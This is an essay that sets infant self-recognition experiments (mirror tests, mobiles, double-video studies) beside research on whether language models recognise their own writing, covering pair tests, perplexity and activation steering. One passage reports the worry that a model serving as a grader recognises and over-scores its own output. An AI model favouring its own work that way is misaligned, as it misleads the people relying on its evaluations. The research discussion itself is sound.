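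Repetition appeared in 95% of the testing bouts under imitation, but it is also weak evidence that infants were checking whether the adult was copying them. A six-month-old may repeat an action because it enjoys the result, as Watson's two-month-olds perhaps did with their toy. Variation is better evidence, because an infant who only wanted the adult to bang the table again would have no reason to change the rhythm. About two-thirds of the testing bouts under imitation included variation or alternation, while the few bouts under contingent responding consisted only of repetition.

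After each condition, the experimenter sat still for 30 seconds. As in Agnetta and Rochat's experiment, the infants' smiles and attempts to re-engage her did not clearly depend on whether she had just been copying them. Infants of this age noticed the copying while it was happening, but there is no sign that they treated the person differently afterwards.

### Testing without passing the mirror test

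In Meltzoff's experiments, observers decided what counted as testing, and other observers might have judged differently. *Self-Awareness and Other-Awareness II* (Asendorpf, Warkentin and Baudonniere, 1996) replaced this judgement with a rule that a computer could apply to a record of what the child did and where it looked. A testing sequence had to last at least 20 seconds and include at least four different activities in a row with the same kind of toy. The child had to look at the adult at least every five seconds, and within three seconds of each change of activity. The rule agreed well with the judgements of observers who watched the videos.

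The children were 18 months old, an age when roughly half of children pass the mirror test. An experimenter first gave them the test and later copied them for up to five minutes in a room with eight pairs of toys. If a child put a toy on their head, she put the matching toy on hers.

Children who failed the mirror test were about as likely to test the woman copying them as children who passed (56% against 57%). This suggests that noticing a copy does not require the same understanding as recognising oneself in a mirror. On average, the first testing sequence began after 69 seconds and lasted 50 seconds. Children who passed the mirror test switched activities more often during that sequence, about 10.5 times a minute against eight, but otherwise the two groups tested in much the same way.

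Asendorpf and colleagues explain this by what each task requires. To notice that an adult is copying it, a child only has to connect its own action with the adult's, and it perceives both at the same moment. To recognise itself in a mirror, they argue, it has to connect the image with an idea of itself that it can't get from looking, because it has never seen its own face directly. Similarly, a language model might detect that its input depends on its output without having anything like an idea of itself.

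The experiment did not include an adult who played actively without copying, so some of the children may have met the rule because they liked changing games and watching the adult. The children changed activities more often during the testing sequences than at other times, but some of that difference is guaranteed because the rule requires at least four activities in a row. Meltzoff's experiments are stronger on this point because the infants in them tested one active adult more than another.

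When the roles were reversed, the behavior of 18-month-olds was more closely related to their mirror test results. The experimenter started a game with one toy and offered the child an identical one. Most children copied her at least briefly, whether or not they had passed the mirror test. But 17 of the 51 who had passed copied her for more than ten seconds, compared with one of the 27 who had failed. Asendorpf and colleagues think that a long shared game requires a child to follow the other person's view of it. They acknowledge a simpler possible explanation, that more sociable children both join in for longer and take more interest in faces in mirrors.

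### Children whom the mirror test misses

Asendorpf and colleagues also doubted that every child who fails the mirror test lacks self-recognition. A child may see the spot of rouge, know whose face it is on and not care. The researchers gave 42 children the usual test. Of these, 19 touched the rouge, 12 clearly failed and 11 gave ambiguous results. Many in this last group stared at their reflection but did nothing about the rouge.

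Another 56 children took a revised test. Beforehand, the experimenter showed each child a doll with rouge on its face and asked the child to help wipe it off. Later, with rouge on the child's own face, she remarked that there was a mark. If the child did not reach for it, she offered a tissue and asked the child to help "clean the face", without pointing to the child or the mirror. Twenty-five children touched the mark before she offered the tissue, and nine more touched it afterwards while watching themselves in the mirror.

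Those nine are the evidence for false negatives, since they would have failed the usual test of self-recognition. If they had only been repeating the game with the doll, without understanding the reflection, they would have been more likely to wipe the mirror. On average, they also copied the experimenter's games for at least as long as the children who had touched the mark without a tissue.

The overall pass rates are less convincing. They rose from 45% in the usual test to 61% in the revised one, but the difference was not statistically significant. The two groups may also have differed in other ways, because the first 45 children to arrive were all assigned the usual test and the rest the revised one. Still, failing a mirror test is poor evidence that a child can't recognise itself, because passing also depends on whether the child wants a clean face.

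### A live partner or a recording

An infant may notice that an adult is responding to it, whether or not the adult copies it. Murray and Trevarthen pioneered the double-video method, which lets researchers study this without changing the adult's face, voice or style. *A Non-Humanoid Robot in the “Uncanny Valley”* (Yamamoto, Tanaka and colleagues, 2009) describes the method. The infant and an adult, often the mother, interact by live video while the experimenters record the adult. The experimenters later play the recording back to the infant.

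The infant then sees a recording of the same person making the same faces and movements, which no longer depend on what the infant does. If the infant now looks away or smiles less, the adult's appearance can't be the reason. Researchers have reported such changes in young infants, although later attempts to repeat the original finding have not always succeeded. One difficulty is that the recording can only be shown after the live exchange, when the infant may be tired or bored. Infants also respond more readily to an adult who is physically present than to one on a screen.

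Yamamoto and colleagues avoided both problems with Keepon, a small rubber robot that can turn, nod, rock and bob. An experimenter controlled the robot remotely so that it responded to each of eight children aged two to three, looking where the child looked and making a sound when the child ignored it. As a yoked control, the researchers then replayed each performance to another child of the same sex and nearly the same age. None of the children had met the robot before, so those who saw the replay were no more tired of it than the others.

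The two groups did not differ significantly in total time spent looking at the robot. But the children who saw the replay gradually looked at the robot less over nearly seven minutes, while those with the responsive robot did not. Children with the responsive robot also tended to stay near their mothers for the first 100 seconds. Yamamoto and colleagues suggest that these children were uneasy about something that looked like a toy but reacted like a person. With only eight children in each group, this is a guess, and the difference between the groups in that first period was only marginally significant. The decline in looking is better evidence that the children noticed the replay, and total looking time alone would not have shown it.

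## How much do the infant experiments show about a sense of self?

An infant who loses interest in a replay has noticed a difference between two displays. Some psychologists describe results like this as early self-awareness. One detailed account, *Five levels of self-awareness as they unfold early in life* (Rochat, 2003), bases its levels on how an individual might interpret a mirror. At level zero, a bird flies into the glass as if it were open space. At level one, an infant detects that the movements it sees perfectly match those it feels. At level two, it explores that match and treats the image as something out in front of its body. Passing the mirror test marks level three, recognising oneself in old photographs marks level four, and thinking about how one looks to other people marks level five. Rochat places newborns at level one and two-month-olds at level two.

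Part of Rochat's evidence for newborns comes from his experiment with Hespos, which found that day-old babies turned their heads towards a touch on the cheek significantly more when it came from an experimenter's finger than when it came from their own hand. But when a baby touches its own cheek, its hand feels the touch too, so the sensations are different. A baby could respond to that difference without any idea that the hand is its own, just as a cricket's hearing can dampen while it chirps without the cricket having an idea of itself. Rochat makes his claim more modest by calling the first two levels implicit, but he also describes an infant at level two as aware that the image in the mirror is unique to itself, and babies could respond as they did in the experiment without that kind of awareness.

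### Rich and lean interpretations

Haith (1998), in *Who Put the Cog in Infant Cognition*, had already objected that such interpretations were "much too rich". He asked how much of the cognition that psychologists reported was in infants' heads rather than in theorists' minds. He was mainly concerned with experiments on what infants know about objects. In one of these, by Wynn, infants saw two objects disappear behind a screen, one at a time and never together. How long they looked afterwards suggested that they remembered both. Haith proposed that a sensory trace of each object might have lasted after it went out of sight. He held that researchers had to rule out every possible perceptual explanation before they inferred knowledge from looking times.

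Spelke, who debated Haith at a conference in 1997, argued in *Nativism, Empiricism, and the Origins of Knowledge* (1998) that no experiment can meet the standard of excluding every alternative explanation, because any result has infinitely many. She also argued that Haith's alternative, lasting sensory traces, was implausible. In adults, sensory traces in a lit room fade at least ten times too quickly to explain the results, and nobody had shown that they last longer in infants. Lasting traces also couldn't explain other experiments in which the objects stayed hidden for much longer or moved while out of sight.

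Spelke's reply is more convincing for hidden objects than for a sense of self. Haith had to invent an unusually long-lasting trace to explain Wynn's results, but the lean explanation of Bahrick and Watson's leg experiments assumes only that infants detect a match between what they feel and what they see on one of the screens. Anyone who believes that the infants recognised the legs as their own must assume this too, because the match is how they would have recognised them. A preference for one screen provides no evidence that they went on to do so. Filippetti and Tsakiris (2018), in *Just Before I Recognize Myself*, likewise point out that infants may detect such matches without recognising the moving body parts as their own. They add that lasting self-recognition also has to work when there is no current movement or touch to match, as with a photograph.

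### Which way infants look

Looking longer at one display does not by itself show that infants recognise themselves in it, because the same amount of looking can have different causes. In *What's in a look?*, Aslin (2007) imagines putting eye-trackers on a woman's husband and her political opponent while she gives a victory speech. Both watch her face steadily, the husband to share her joy and the opponent to find something useful for the next election. The recordings look much the same, and only someone who already knew who the two men were could explain them.

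Infants' preferences for faces are just as hard to interpret. Several studies have found that infants aged four to nine months prefer looking at another infant's face to looking at their own. Nielsen and colleagues followed infants from nine to 24 months and found that a preference for their own face appeared when they began to pass the mirror test. Filippetti and Tsakiris found nearly the opposite in 26 infants aged 18 months. The 11 who failed the mirror test looked longer at their own photograph, while the 15 who passed had no clear preference.

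Psychologists can explain either pattern as a step towards self-recognition. Infants may look at their own face because they have recognised it, or because they are still learning what it looks like. Filippetti and Tsakiris predicted the second pattern, which is a point in its favour. They also predicted that it would be stronger when an experimenter stroked the infant's cheek in time with strokes on the screen, but the timing made no difference.

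Preferences for contingency raise the same problem. *Self or (M)other?* (Maister, Hodossy and colleagues, 2020) cites a study of six-month-olds whose parents reported difficulties in social interaction. These infants looked longer at a live video of their own legs than at a delayed one, which the paper describes as a weaker ability to tell self from other. But infants have to tell the two videos apart to prefer either one. Their preference for the live video shows a difference in interest and may not reflect any difference in ability.

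Maister and colleagues showed 21 infants of six to eight months two videos of a woman's cheek being stroked with a brush. In one video, the strokes matched those the infant felt, and in the other they came three seconds earlier or later. The infants preferred the matching video when the woman was their mother, but not when she was a stranger. Maister and colleagues suggest that infants' sense of their own body overlaps with their sense of their mother's. Another possible explanation is that the infants paid closer attention to a face they knew and so were more likely to notice the match. Either way, the lack of preference with a stranger is hard to explain by a simple rule that infants prefer whatever matches their own body, although newborns did prefer matching strokes on the face of an infant they had never seen.

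Looking time can still be informative when preferences conflict, as Spelke's account of another line of research shows. After watching a moving object whose middle was hidden, four-month-olds looked longer at a broken object than at a complete one, which suggests that they had perceived the hidden object as a single piece. Newborns showed the opposite preference, and two-month-olds had none. Johnson and Aslin then made the movement easier to see in three different ways, and each time the two-month-olds also perceived a single object. They had lacked a preference because the original movement was hard for them to detect. A series of experiments that changed one feature at a time could explain a result that would have settled very little on its own.

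Aslin recommends looking for patterns across many experiments and adding other measurements, such as heart rate and brain activity, that can help distinguish between explanations.

### A simulated infant

Infants' actions might be better evidence of a sense of self than where they look. In the mobile task, which Carolyn Rovee-Collier and her colleagues used for decades to study infant memory, a ribbon connects an infant's ankle to an overhead mobile, so kicking moves the mobile. Within minutes, three-month-olds typically kick two or three times as often as before. Some researchers take this as evidence of a sense of agency, the experience of controlling one's own actions and, through them, events in the world. In *What senses of agency can infants have?*, Zaadnoordijk, Hunnius and colleagues warn against assuming that infants have this experience.

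In 2018, Zaadnoordijk and colleagues tested what the extra kicking requires by building a "babybot", a simulated infant that does not represent cause and effect. According to *Infants and Mobiles* (Xu and Triesch, 2026), the program treats the mobile's movement as a reward and more often performs the actions that produce it.

Suppose each of the babybot's four limbs starts with the same small chance of moving, and only the right leg is connected to the mobile. When the right leg moves, the mobile swings, and the program raises the chance that this leg will move again. It raises the left arm's chance only when the arm moves at the same time as the right leg. Before long the right leg moves much more often than the other limbs. The program has stored a tendency to move that leg, but nothing that represents the leg as the cause of the swinging.

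The babybot reproduced the increase in movement of the connected limb, which many researchers had interpreted as a sign that infants understand their effect on the mobile. Zaadnoordijk and colleagues concluded that the increase is not enough, by itself, to show that an infant has a sense of agency. The result doesn't show that infants work like the babybot.

Zaadnoordijk and colleagues identified a pattern that the babybot failed to reproduce. When an experimenter disconnects the mobile, some infants briefly kick even more, as a person might flick a broken light switch several times. Psychologists call this an extinction burst. The babybot does not predict that the mobile will move, so it does not kick more when the reward stops. The team recommended that researchers focus on behaviour of this kind, which might require an infant to have learned about causes.

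### Does the burst show more?

Xu and Triesch object that the babybot starts with part of the answer. Its designers decided in advance that movement of the mobile was rewarding, while a real infant has to find out which of its many actions affects which of the many events around it. They built a program without a built-in reward. For each limb, it compares how the mobile moves when that limb is in a given state with how the mobile moves overall:

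C(m | a) = W₂(p(m | a), p(m))

Here m is the mobile's movement, a is the state of the limb (moving or still), and each p is a probability distribution. W₂ is the Wasserstein-2 distance, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. If the mobile hangs almost still unless the right leg kicks, its movements during right-leg kicks will differ greatly from its movements overall, and the right leg gets a high score. An unconnected arm gets a score near zero. The program then moves the high-scoring limbs more often. Because the score reflects any difference in the mobile's movement, the program can also learn that a kick stops a moving mobile, which a program rewarded for movement fails to learn.

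This program did not produce a burst either. The connected limb quickly became less active after the disconnection. Xu and Triesch therefore added a measure of surprise, which makes the program repeat an action when its result had a low predicted probability. The revised program kicked more when the mobile unexpectedly stayed still.

Xu and Triesch report that the same surprise mechanism also produces a burst when they combine it with a simple reinforcement model, which undermines the burst as a test of causal understanding. In *A computational model of infant sensorimotor exploration in the mobile paradigm*, Spisak, Wermter and colleagues (2025) built another simulated infant, which predicts the results of its actions and has a preferred level of activity. It also moves the connected limb most, and they report that it sometimes has a burst after the disconnection. A burst may therefore show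 that an infant expected the mobile to move, but an infant can have that expectation without any idea of itself as the cause.

Brain recordings support the link with expectation. *From movement to action*, a later study by Zaadnoordijk and colleagues, used scalp electrodes to record brain activity in infants aged three to four and a half months. The infants' movements triggered sights and sounds until the researchers broke the connection. Some infants then showed a mismatch negativity, a brain response to a break in a learned pattern, about 200 to 350 milliseconds after they began to move. Those infants also had a stronger burst of movement in the limb that had been connected. Zaadnoordijk and colleagues interpret this as evidence of a causal model. But they grouped the infants by brain response, so the infants in one group could have shown both effects because they were more alert.

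The burst also does not appear reliably. In *Infant Vocal Behavior During Contingent Vocal Imitation and Its Interruption*, Diprossimo, Meyer and colleagues (2026) gave 30 infants aged five to six months a toy monkey that repeated the sounds they made. The infants vocalised increasingly over the three minutes that the toy was on. When an experimenter secretly switched it off, their vocalising rose and then fell, as in a burst, but the pattern was not statistically significant. It is also uncertain whether the imitation caused the increase while the toy was on, because there was no comparison group with a toy that made sounds at unrelated times. The infants may have vocalised more simply because they were excited.

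The timing of infants' movements may be more informative than their number. Kelso, in *How Do Babies Realize They Can Influence the World?*, describes infants who moved, paused and moved again, as if to check whether the mobile would stop when they did. One infant doubled her activity while connected to the mobile, so a researcher who only counted kicks would have classed her as a successful learner, but she showed no such signs of discovering her effect on it.

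### Weak results in the laboratory

Researchers ran most of the mobile experiments in infants' homes, and the task has been much less reliable in laboratories. In *6-Month-Old Infants' Sensitivity to Contingency in a Variant of the Mobile Paradigm*, Popescu, Dauphin and colleagues (2021) describe a laboratory study that lost 70% of its infants by the last phase, whereas similar procedures at home lost at most 5%. Another laboratory study kept 54 infants and excluded 153. Infants in that series of studies cried, sucked their fingers, rolled over or became drowsy. The calm, attentive infants who remain may not be typical.

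Jacquey, Popescu and colleagues (2019) tested 104 infants aged four, six and eight months in *Development of body knowledge as measured by arm differentiation in infants*. They lost relatively few infants but found only a weak effect. Moving one arm made a smiling face move on a screen, except for infants in a yoked control group. Overall, the two groups moved their arms about the same amount, but infants who controlled the face became active more quickly and moved the connected arm more than the other one. Older infants were no better at this than younger ones, although earlier research had suggested that infants gradually learn to move only the relevant limb.

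Popescu and colleagues then redesigned the task for six-month-olds. They replaced the distant screen with a bracelet on each wrist, which lit up and played tones for half a second when one arm moved sharply enough. The required movement started small and increased in steps, to help the infants discover the connection. The researchers also measured activity every ten seconds instead of every minute, and found signs that infants were sensitive to the connection within a minute of its starting. Averaging over longer periods could easily hide such an early effect. The new version changed several things at once, so it can't show which change helped.

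Sen and Gredebäck raised a different concern about the older mobile studies. In many of these, researchers counted infants as having learned only if they kicked at least 1.5 times their original rate in two of any three consecutive minutes, and excluded the others from memory tests. Suppose an infant averages ten kicks a minute but happens to make only six while the experimenter measures its original rate. Two later minutes with nine kicks each would then count as learning, although the infant's average rate had not changed. When Sen and Gredebäck simulated random kicking, this selection often produced apparent evidence of memory.

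In *Commentary on the scientific rigor of Sen and Gredebäck's simulation*, Cuevas, Adler and colleagues (2023) reply that real infants pass the criterion far more often than the simulated ones did. More than half of the simulated infants failed it, while the experiments excluded an average of 8.4% of infants for failing it. With a distribution of kicks that Cuevas and colleagues consider more realistic, only 4% to 5% of infants would pass by chance.

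This is convincing evidence against the idea that all the kicking reported in the literature was random. Establishing why the infants kicked more still requires a yoked control. One laboratory study found that 71% of four-month-olds reached 1.5 times their original kicking rate, but it had no such control.

Experiments with live and recorded video of people have also had mixed results. Rochat, Neisser and Marian reported in *Are Young Infants Sensitive to Interpersonal Contingency?* (1998) that they could not reproduce the original double-video finding. Nadel, Carchon and colleagues had more success in *Expectancies for Social Contingency in 2-Month-Olds* (1999), where they switched from live video to a recording and back without a break. This design answers the objection that infants react to the recording because they are tired, since a tired infant should not recover when the live video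 returns. The effect may therefore be real, but it depends too much on the procedure for one success or failure to settle what young infants can do.

### The dispute over newborn imitation

In 1977, Meltzoff and Moore reported that babies two to three weeks old copied adults who stuck out their tongues or opened their mouths. A baby can't see its own face, so to copy the adult it would have to connect a movement it sees with one it can only feel. Bahrick and Watson cited newborn imitation to support their account, and Rochat cites it as evidence for his first two levels. He also cites a later experiment in which six-week-olds gradually moved their tongues to the side after watching an adult do so.

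Critics suggest that newborns simply stick out their tongues when something excites them, and that a moving face is exciting. To rule this out, researchers have to show that babies stick out their tongues more when they see a tongue than when they see other interesting things. *Comprehensive Longitudinal Study Challenges the Existence of Neonatal Imitation in Humans* (Oostenbroek, Suddendorf and colleagues, 2016) tested 106 infants at one, three, six and nine weeks, using 11 different displays. The infants were as likely to produce a gesture after watching something else as after watching the gesture itself.

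Meltzoff, Murray and colleagues (2018) replied in *Re-examination of Oostenbroek et al. (2016)* that the experiment had 11 design flaws that made imitation harder to detect. They reanalysed the data and found significant imitation of tongue protrusion at all four ages. Even if they are right, this result supports a much narrower claim than a general ability to copy faces, and excitement explains tongue protrusion more easily than it explains any other gesture.

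A meta-analysis did not end the disagreement. *Does Neonatal Imitation Exist?* (Davis, Redshaw and colleagues, 2021) combined 336 results from 33 groups of newborns and found a fairly large average effect of 0.68 standard deviations, but the results varied widely. None of the 13 differences in method it examined explained this variation, although the variation was associated with the researchers' affiliation. Some teams may have a better procedure for bringing out imitation, or they may have made choices in testing and analysis that favoured finding it, and the average effect doesn't show which.

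If newborns turn out not to imitate, Rochat's account of the first weeks loses some of its support. That would have very little effect on the evidence from the leg experiments, which showed that five-month-olds preferred one screen over the other.

### Mirrors and cradles

Most of these studies tested families in Western countries, and the mirror test gives different results elsewhere. In *Cultural Variations in Children's Mirror Self-Recognition* (2011), Broesch, Callaghan and colleagues put a mark on the faces of 82 Kenyan children between 18 months and six years old. Only two touched or removed it when they saw themselves in a mirror. In further tests, most children in the United States and Canada responded to the mark, but considerably fewer did in Fiji, Saint Lucia, Grenada and Peru.

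It is hard to believe that nearly all of the Kenyan children, some of them old enough for school, lacked a sense of self. They may have been unsure whether they were allowed to remove a mark that an adult had put on their face. Asendorpf and colleagues had already shown that some children who fail the usual test respond when an adult invites them to clean their face. The Kenyan results suggest that almost an entire group can fail the test despite having a sense of self.

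Small changes in procedure also affect the results. Filippetti and Tsakiris describe a version of the mirror test by Povinelli and colleagues in which children aged two to four saw a sticker on their head in a video from three minutes earlier. Only the four-year-olds reached for the sticker in significant numbers. Many younger children pass the ordinary mirror test. Later research suggests that they may do worse with the video partly because they depend on the live match between their own movements and the image, and partly because they find video harder to understand than a mirror.

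Detecting contingency seems to depend less on how a child grows up. *Effects of Gahvora Cradling on Learning, Motor Behavior, and Expression of Affect* (Karasik, Robinson and Dodojonova, 2026) tested 26 three-month-olds in Tajikistan, where infants that age spend 18 to 22 hours a day in a gahvora, a cradle that binds the limbs, body and head. If infants needed a lot of practice moving freely to notice what their movements do, these infants should have struggled with the mobile.

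In a study done in infants' homes, a researcher connected one of each infant's legs to a mobile for nine minutes. The infants came to kick more with that leg than with the other, and they kept kicking above their original rate after the researcher disconnected it. Infants who had just come out of the cradle kicked less at first but caught up by the end. The study had no yoked group, but the second leg is a useful control because general excitement should affect both legs.

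The infants also fussed more after the disconnection, and Karasik and colleagues conclude that the infants had formed an expectation about the mobile. This is plausible, but the disconnection always came last, when infants are most likely to be tired. The study had no group of infants who grew up without the cradle, so it can't show that the Tajik infants learned as quickly as others. The result is evidence of an early and robust ability to learn from contingency, but it doesn't show that the infants felt in control, since the babybot also comes to favour the connected limb.

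### Rules for interpreting the results

Spelke proposed four guidelines that both sides of her debate with Haith could accept. Researchers should judge theories by evidence instead of intuition, and should not presume any hypothesis true or false until someone proves otherwise. They should demand evidence for simple sensory explanations as well as for richer ones, and every theory should account for all the relevant findings. The disputes over infants' sense of self suggest some more specific rules:

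- A reliable preference in either direction shows that infants can tell two displays apart. Before researchers interpret it as self-recognition, they should say in advance which direction they expect and what the opposite result would mean.
- If a simple program produces the same behaviour as an infant, that behaviour can't be evidence for an ability the program lacks. When researchers find a behaviour that the program does not produce, they should check whether a small addition, such as a response to surprise, would produce it.
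- An increase in activity is evidence of contingency detection only if it exceeds the increase in a yoked group, or in a limb that has no effect. Researchers should also report how many infants they excluded and why.
- A failure shows that an ability is missing only if the infant was attentive, understood the situation and had a reason to respond.
- Detecting a match, expecting an effect, experiencing oneself as its cause and having a lasting idea of oneself are separate claims. Evidence for one of them does not count as evidence for the next.

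## Can language models recognise text they wrote?

A language model that is shown text it wrote in an earlier, separate conversation, without the role labels used in the experiments of Li and colleagues, is in a similar position to a child looking at an old photograph of themselves. The child has no live movement to match, and can recognise the face only by knowing what it looks like.

Since 2024, researchers have run many tests of authorship recognition, in which a model must judge from a text's content and style alone. Some researchers report that models reliably recognise their own writing, while others report that they do no better than chance. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how the researchers asked the question and whose texts they used for comparison.

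### Two findings from 2024

In 2024, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng asked models to tell their own news summaries from those written by other models and by people. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the models had some ability to do this and became very good at it after further training. The better a model recognised its own text, the more strongly it tended to prefer that text. This was worrying because a model used as a grader might recognise its own work and give it a higher mark.

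Davidson, Surkov and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Recognition in Language Models*, reached a different conclusion. They based their test on the security questions companies ask because few people besides the customer know the answers, such as the name of the customer's kindergarten teacher. They told ten models to write questions that would help each model recognise its own answers later. One question asked for any person, object or concept, with three unique attributes or powers. All ten models then answered the questions without knowing what they were for. Each model was then shown a question with two, three or five of the answers and had to pick its own, so guessing would have been right 50%, 33% or 20% of the time.

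The researchers removed answers in which a model named itself or its maker. They also varied the order of the answers, because some models favoured whichever came first or last.

Some models did better than chance, but others scored well under 50% when choosing between two answers. A model that can't recognise its own answers should score about 50%, so a much lower score needs another explanation. Weaker models kept picking stronger models' answers, while stronger models picked their own. Apart from GPT-4, the order roughly matched public rankings of general ability. When Davidson and colleagues asked the models which answer they preferred, without mentioning authorship, the overall pattern stayed the same. The models seemed to be picking the answer they judged best, and a strong model that does this will look as if it recognises itself.

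For a few questions, some models picked their own answer more than 90% of the time. These answers often had a giveaway, such as a stock opening, a refusal or unusual formatting. Llama 3 70B, for example, tended to compliment the user. Such habits are part of a model's style, so using them counts as authorship recognition, though a shallow form. But the models did no better on questions they had written themselves, which suggests that they couldn't predict what would distinguish their answers.

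### Pairs, single texts and lists of names

A model can have the same ability in two tests and score very differently. To compare tests with different numbers of answers, Davidson and colleagues assumed that a model gives each answer a score for how much it seems like its own, then picks the highest:

score of another model's answer ~ N(0, 1)

score of its own answer ~ N(X, 1)

Each score varies at random around an average, with a standard deviation of 1. The average is 0 for other models' answers and X for the model's own. If X is 0, the model is guessing, and a higher X means better recognition. The same idea applies to a single text if the model answers "yes" whenever the score is above some cut-off. The table shows how often a model with an X of 1 would be right. The single-text figures assume that the model wrote half of the texts.

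| Question | Chance | Accuracy if X = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Which of these two texts is yours? | 50% | 76% |
| Which of these five texts is yours? | 20% | 49% |
| Is this text yours? (cut-off of 0.5) | 50% | 69% |
| Is this text yours? (cut-off of 2) | 50% | 57% |

With the higher cut-off, the model answers "yes" for only 16% of its own texts and 2% of the others. It seems almost unable to recognise its own writing, although its ability hasn't changed. Showing the model a pair of texts avoids this problem because it has to choose one, however high its cut-off for claiming authorship. The model can also compare the two styles directly, but the drawback is that it can just as easily compare their quality.

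Naming the author from a list is even harder, because the model needs information about how the other candidates write, has to treat those candidates as real, and must not avoid naming itself.

In *Know Thyself?* (Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025), ten models each wrote 100 texts of about 100 words and 100 of about 500 words, and every model judged all of the texts one at a time. In the first test, each model answered yes or no to whether it had written the text. Only one text in ten was its own, so always answering "no" would have scored 90%. The models averaged 82% on the short texts and 72% on the long ones. In the second test, they chose the author from a list of all ten models and were right between 10% and 11% of the time, where guessing would have scored 10%.

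Only four of the ten models named themselves as the author of any long text, and five did so for short ones. For the long texts, 97.7% of answers named a GPT or Claude model, although these models had written only 40% of the texts. GPT-4.1 named itself every time, so it was right only about the texts it had written.

The models' written reasoning suggests why they answered this way. In one case, GPT-5 leaned towards "no" on the grounds that it was unwise to claim authorship without being certain. In another, it ruled out GPT-5 because its reasoning assumed that no such model had been released yet. Several models associated good writing with GPT and Claude. These explanations are little evidence of whether the models could tell the styles apart. A model may have the relevant information and not act on it, like a child in the mirror test who sees the rouge and doesn't care. The experiment is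 convincing evidence that these models did not recognise their own text when asked in this way, but weaker evidence that they couldn't.

### How much is a preference for quality?

In *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026) tested up to 21 models in several formats to find out why the earlier results conflicted. The models judged summaries, code, chat replies and answers to safety-related questions, either in pairs or one at a time. Each pair appeared twice, with the order swapped. For single texts, the researchers told the model in the prompt that half were its own. They gave equal weight to its accuracy on its own texts and on other models' texts, so a model that always said "no" scored 50%.

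When shown pairs of texts, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 recognised their own about 80% of the time or more for every kind of text, and Qwen 3.0 80B reached about 95% on summaries. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite scored significantly below 50% on several kinds. When shown single texts, most models scored much closer to 50%.

St. Amand and colleagues then compared each model's accuracy with its Arena rating, a score based on which of two answers people prefer. When a model had to pick its own text from a pair, its accuracy rose by about 15 percentage points for every 100 points its rating was above that of the model that wrote the other text. When the two ratings were equal, accuracy averaged 60%. If this trend holds, a model rated 200 points below the other would pick its own text only about 30% of the time, much as the weaker models did in Davidson and colleagues' experiment.

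If the models chose only by quality, their accuracy at equal ratings should be 50%. In pairs, it was above 50% for 21 of the 23 models and settings, and clearly above for 17. The table gives some of these estimates.

| Model | Two texts | One text |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.0 80B | 78% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 72% | 62% |
| GPT-4.1 | 53% | 60% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 44% | 46% |

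A model that does well in one format won't necessarily do well in the other. Qwen and Gemini 2.5 Pro seem to need a second text for comparison, while GPT-4.1 does better without one.

Differences in quality could explain some of the accuracy that remains at equal ratings, because an Arena rating describes a model's answers in general, and a model may write better summaries than its rating suggests. St. Amand and colleagues also did not control for text length or whether the answers were correct. When they looked only at pairs of models rated within 20 points of each other, some still did better than chance, but there were too few comparisons to be sure.

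### What one small model learned

In *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) had this small chat model summarise some texts and continue others. The model then tried to tell its own versions from those of people and other models, both in pairs and one at a time. The length of the texts affected the results.

For single texts, Ackerman and Panickssery checked whether the model gave "yes" a higher probability after its own text than after another author's version. A model could pass this test even if it always answered "no", which may be why they found recognition in a format where Bai and colleagues found almost none.

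Llama's texts were often longer than those by people, and it used length as a clue to which were its own. When the researchers trimmed the texts to equal length and removed openings such as "Sure", the model lost most of its ability to tell its own texts from those of other models. It could still tell them from human writing. In the first round of results, it was right for about 66% to 73% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

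The base model, Llama3-8b before the post-training that turned it into a chat assistant, could not reliably recognise its own writing. Ackerman and Panickssery suggest that the chat model learned what its own output looks like during post-training. The base model's writing may also have been less distinctive and so harder to recognise. However, the base model also had trouble when comparing the chat model's text with human writing, which favours Ackerman and Panickssery's explanation.

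However, the chat model may only have learned what AI writing looks like. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had written none of these texts, could also tell Llama's texts from human ones more often than chance. A test that compares a model's text only with human writing therefore can't show that the model recognises the text as its own.

Ackerman and Panickssery also examined the model's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer as it processes a text. They found a direction in these numbers that was related to claims of authorship. By shifting the activations one way or the other along this direction, they could make the model claim or deny having written a text. When they did this while the model was reading, they could make it treat any text as its own.

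The model therefore has an internal signal that affects whether it claims to have written a text. The researchers changed the signal and the model's claims changed with it, which is stronger evidence than a correlation. But they could also switch the signal on for text the model had never seen, so it represents something like a belief about authorship and may be wrong. The result doesn't explain which features of a text normally activate the signal.

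### Low surprise

A model might not need to know anything about its own style if it simply claimed whatever it found easy to predict. The usual measure of this is perplexity:

PPL = exp(−(1/T) × Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁))

T is the number of tokens in the text, and p is the probability the model gave to each token after reading the ones before it. If the model gave every token a probability of one half, the perplexity would be 2, and if it gave every token one tenth, it would be 10. A model mostly writes tokens to which it gives high probability, so its own text should usually have low perplexity.

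Llama3-8b-Instruct seems to have made little use of this clue, since its choices correlated only weakly and inconsistently with perplexity. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* reports a clearer counterexample. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct could predict famous passages, such as the Declaration of Independence, with great confidence, but it almost never claimed to have written them. By contrast, it gave a probability of 0.85 to 0.88 to having written its own one-sentence news summaries. Low surprise is therefore not enough to make a model claim authorship, though it might still matter for less famous texts whose author the model doesn't already know.

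Perplexity also depends on what else the model has read. A summary is much easier to predict after the article it summarises than without it. *LLM Self-Recognition* (Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder, 2026) used 8,192 BBC news articles to test whether four small models' own summaries could be told apart from human ones. The score is the chance that a method ranks a random summary by the model as more likely to be the model's than a random human one, so guessing gives 50%. Perplexity alone scored between 97% and nearly 100% when the article was in the model's context, and between 32% and 52% when it wasn't.

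Ardoin and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on the models' activations, and it scored over 98% with or without the article. The activations evidently contain information about authorship that perplexity doesn't capture. But the classifier was trained on examples with known authors, so its score doesn't show that the models use this information when answering a question. The other texts were all written by humans, so the classifier may have learned to detect AI text in general.

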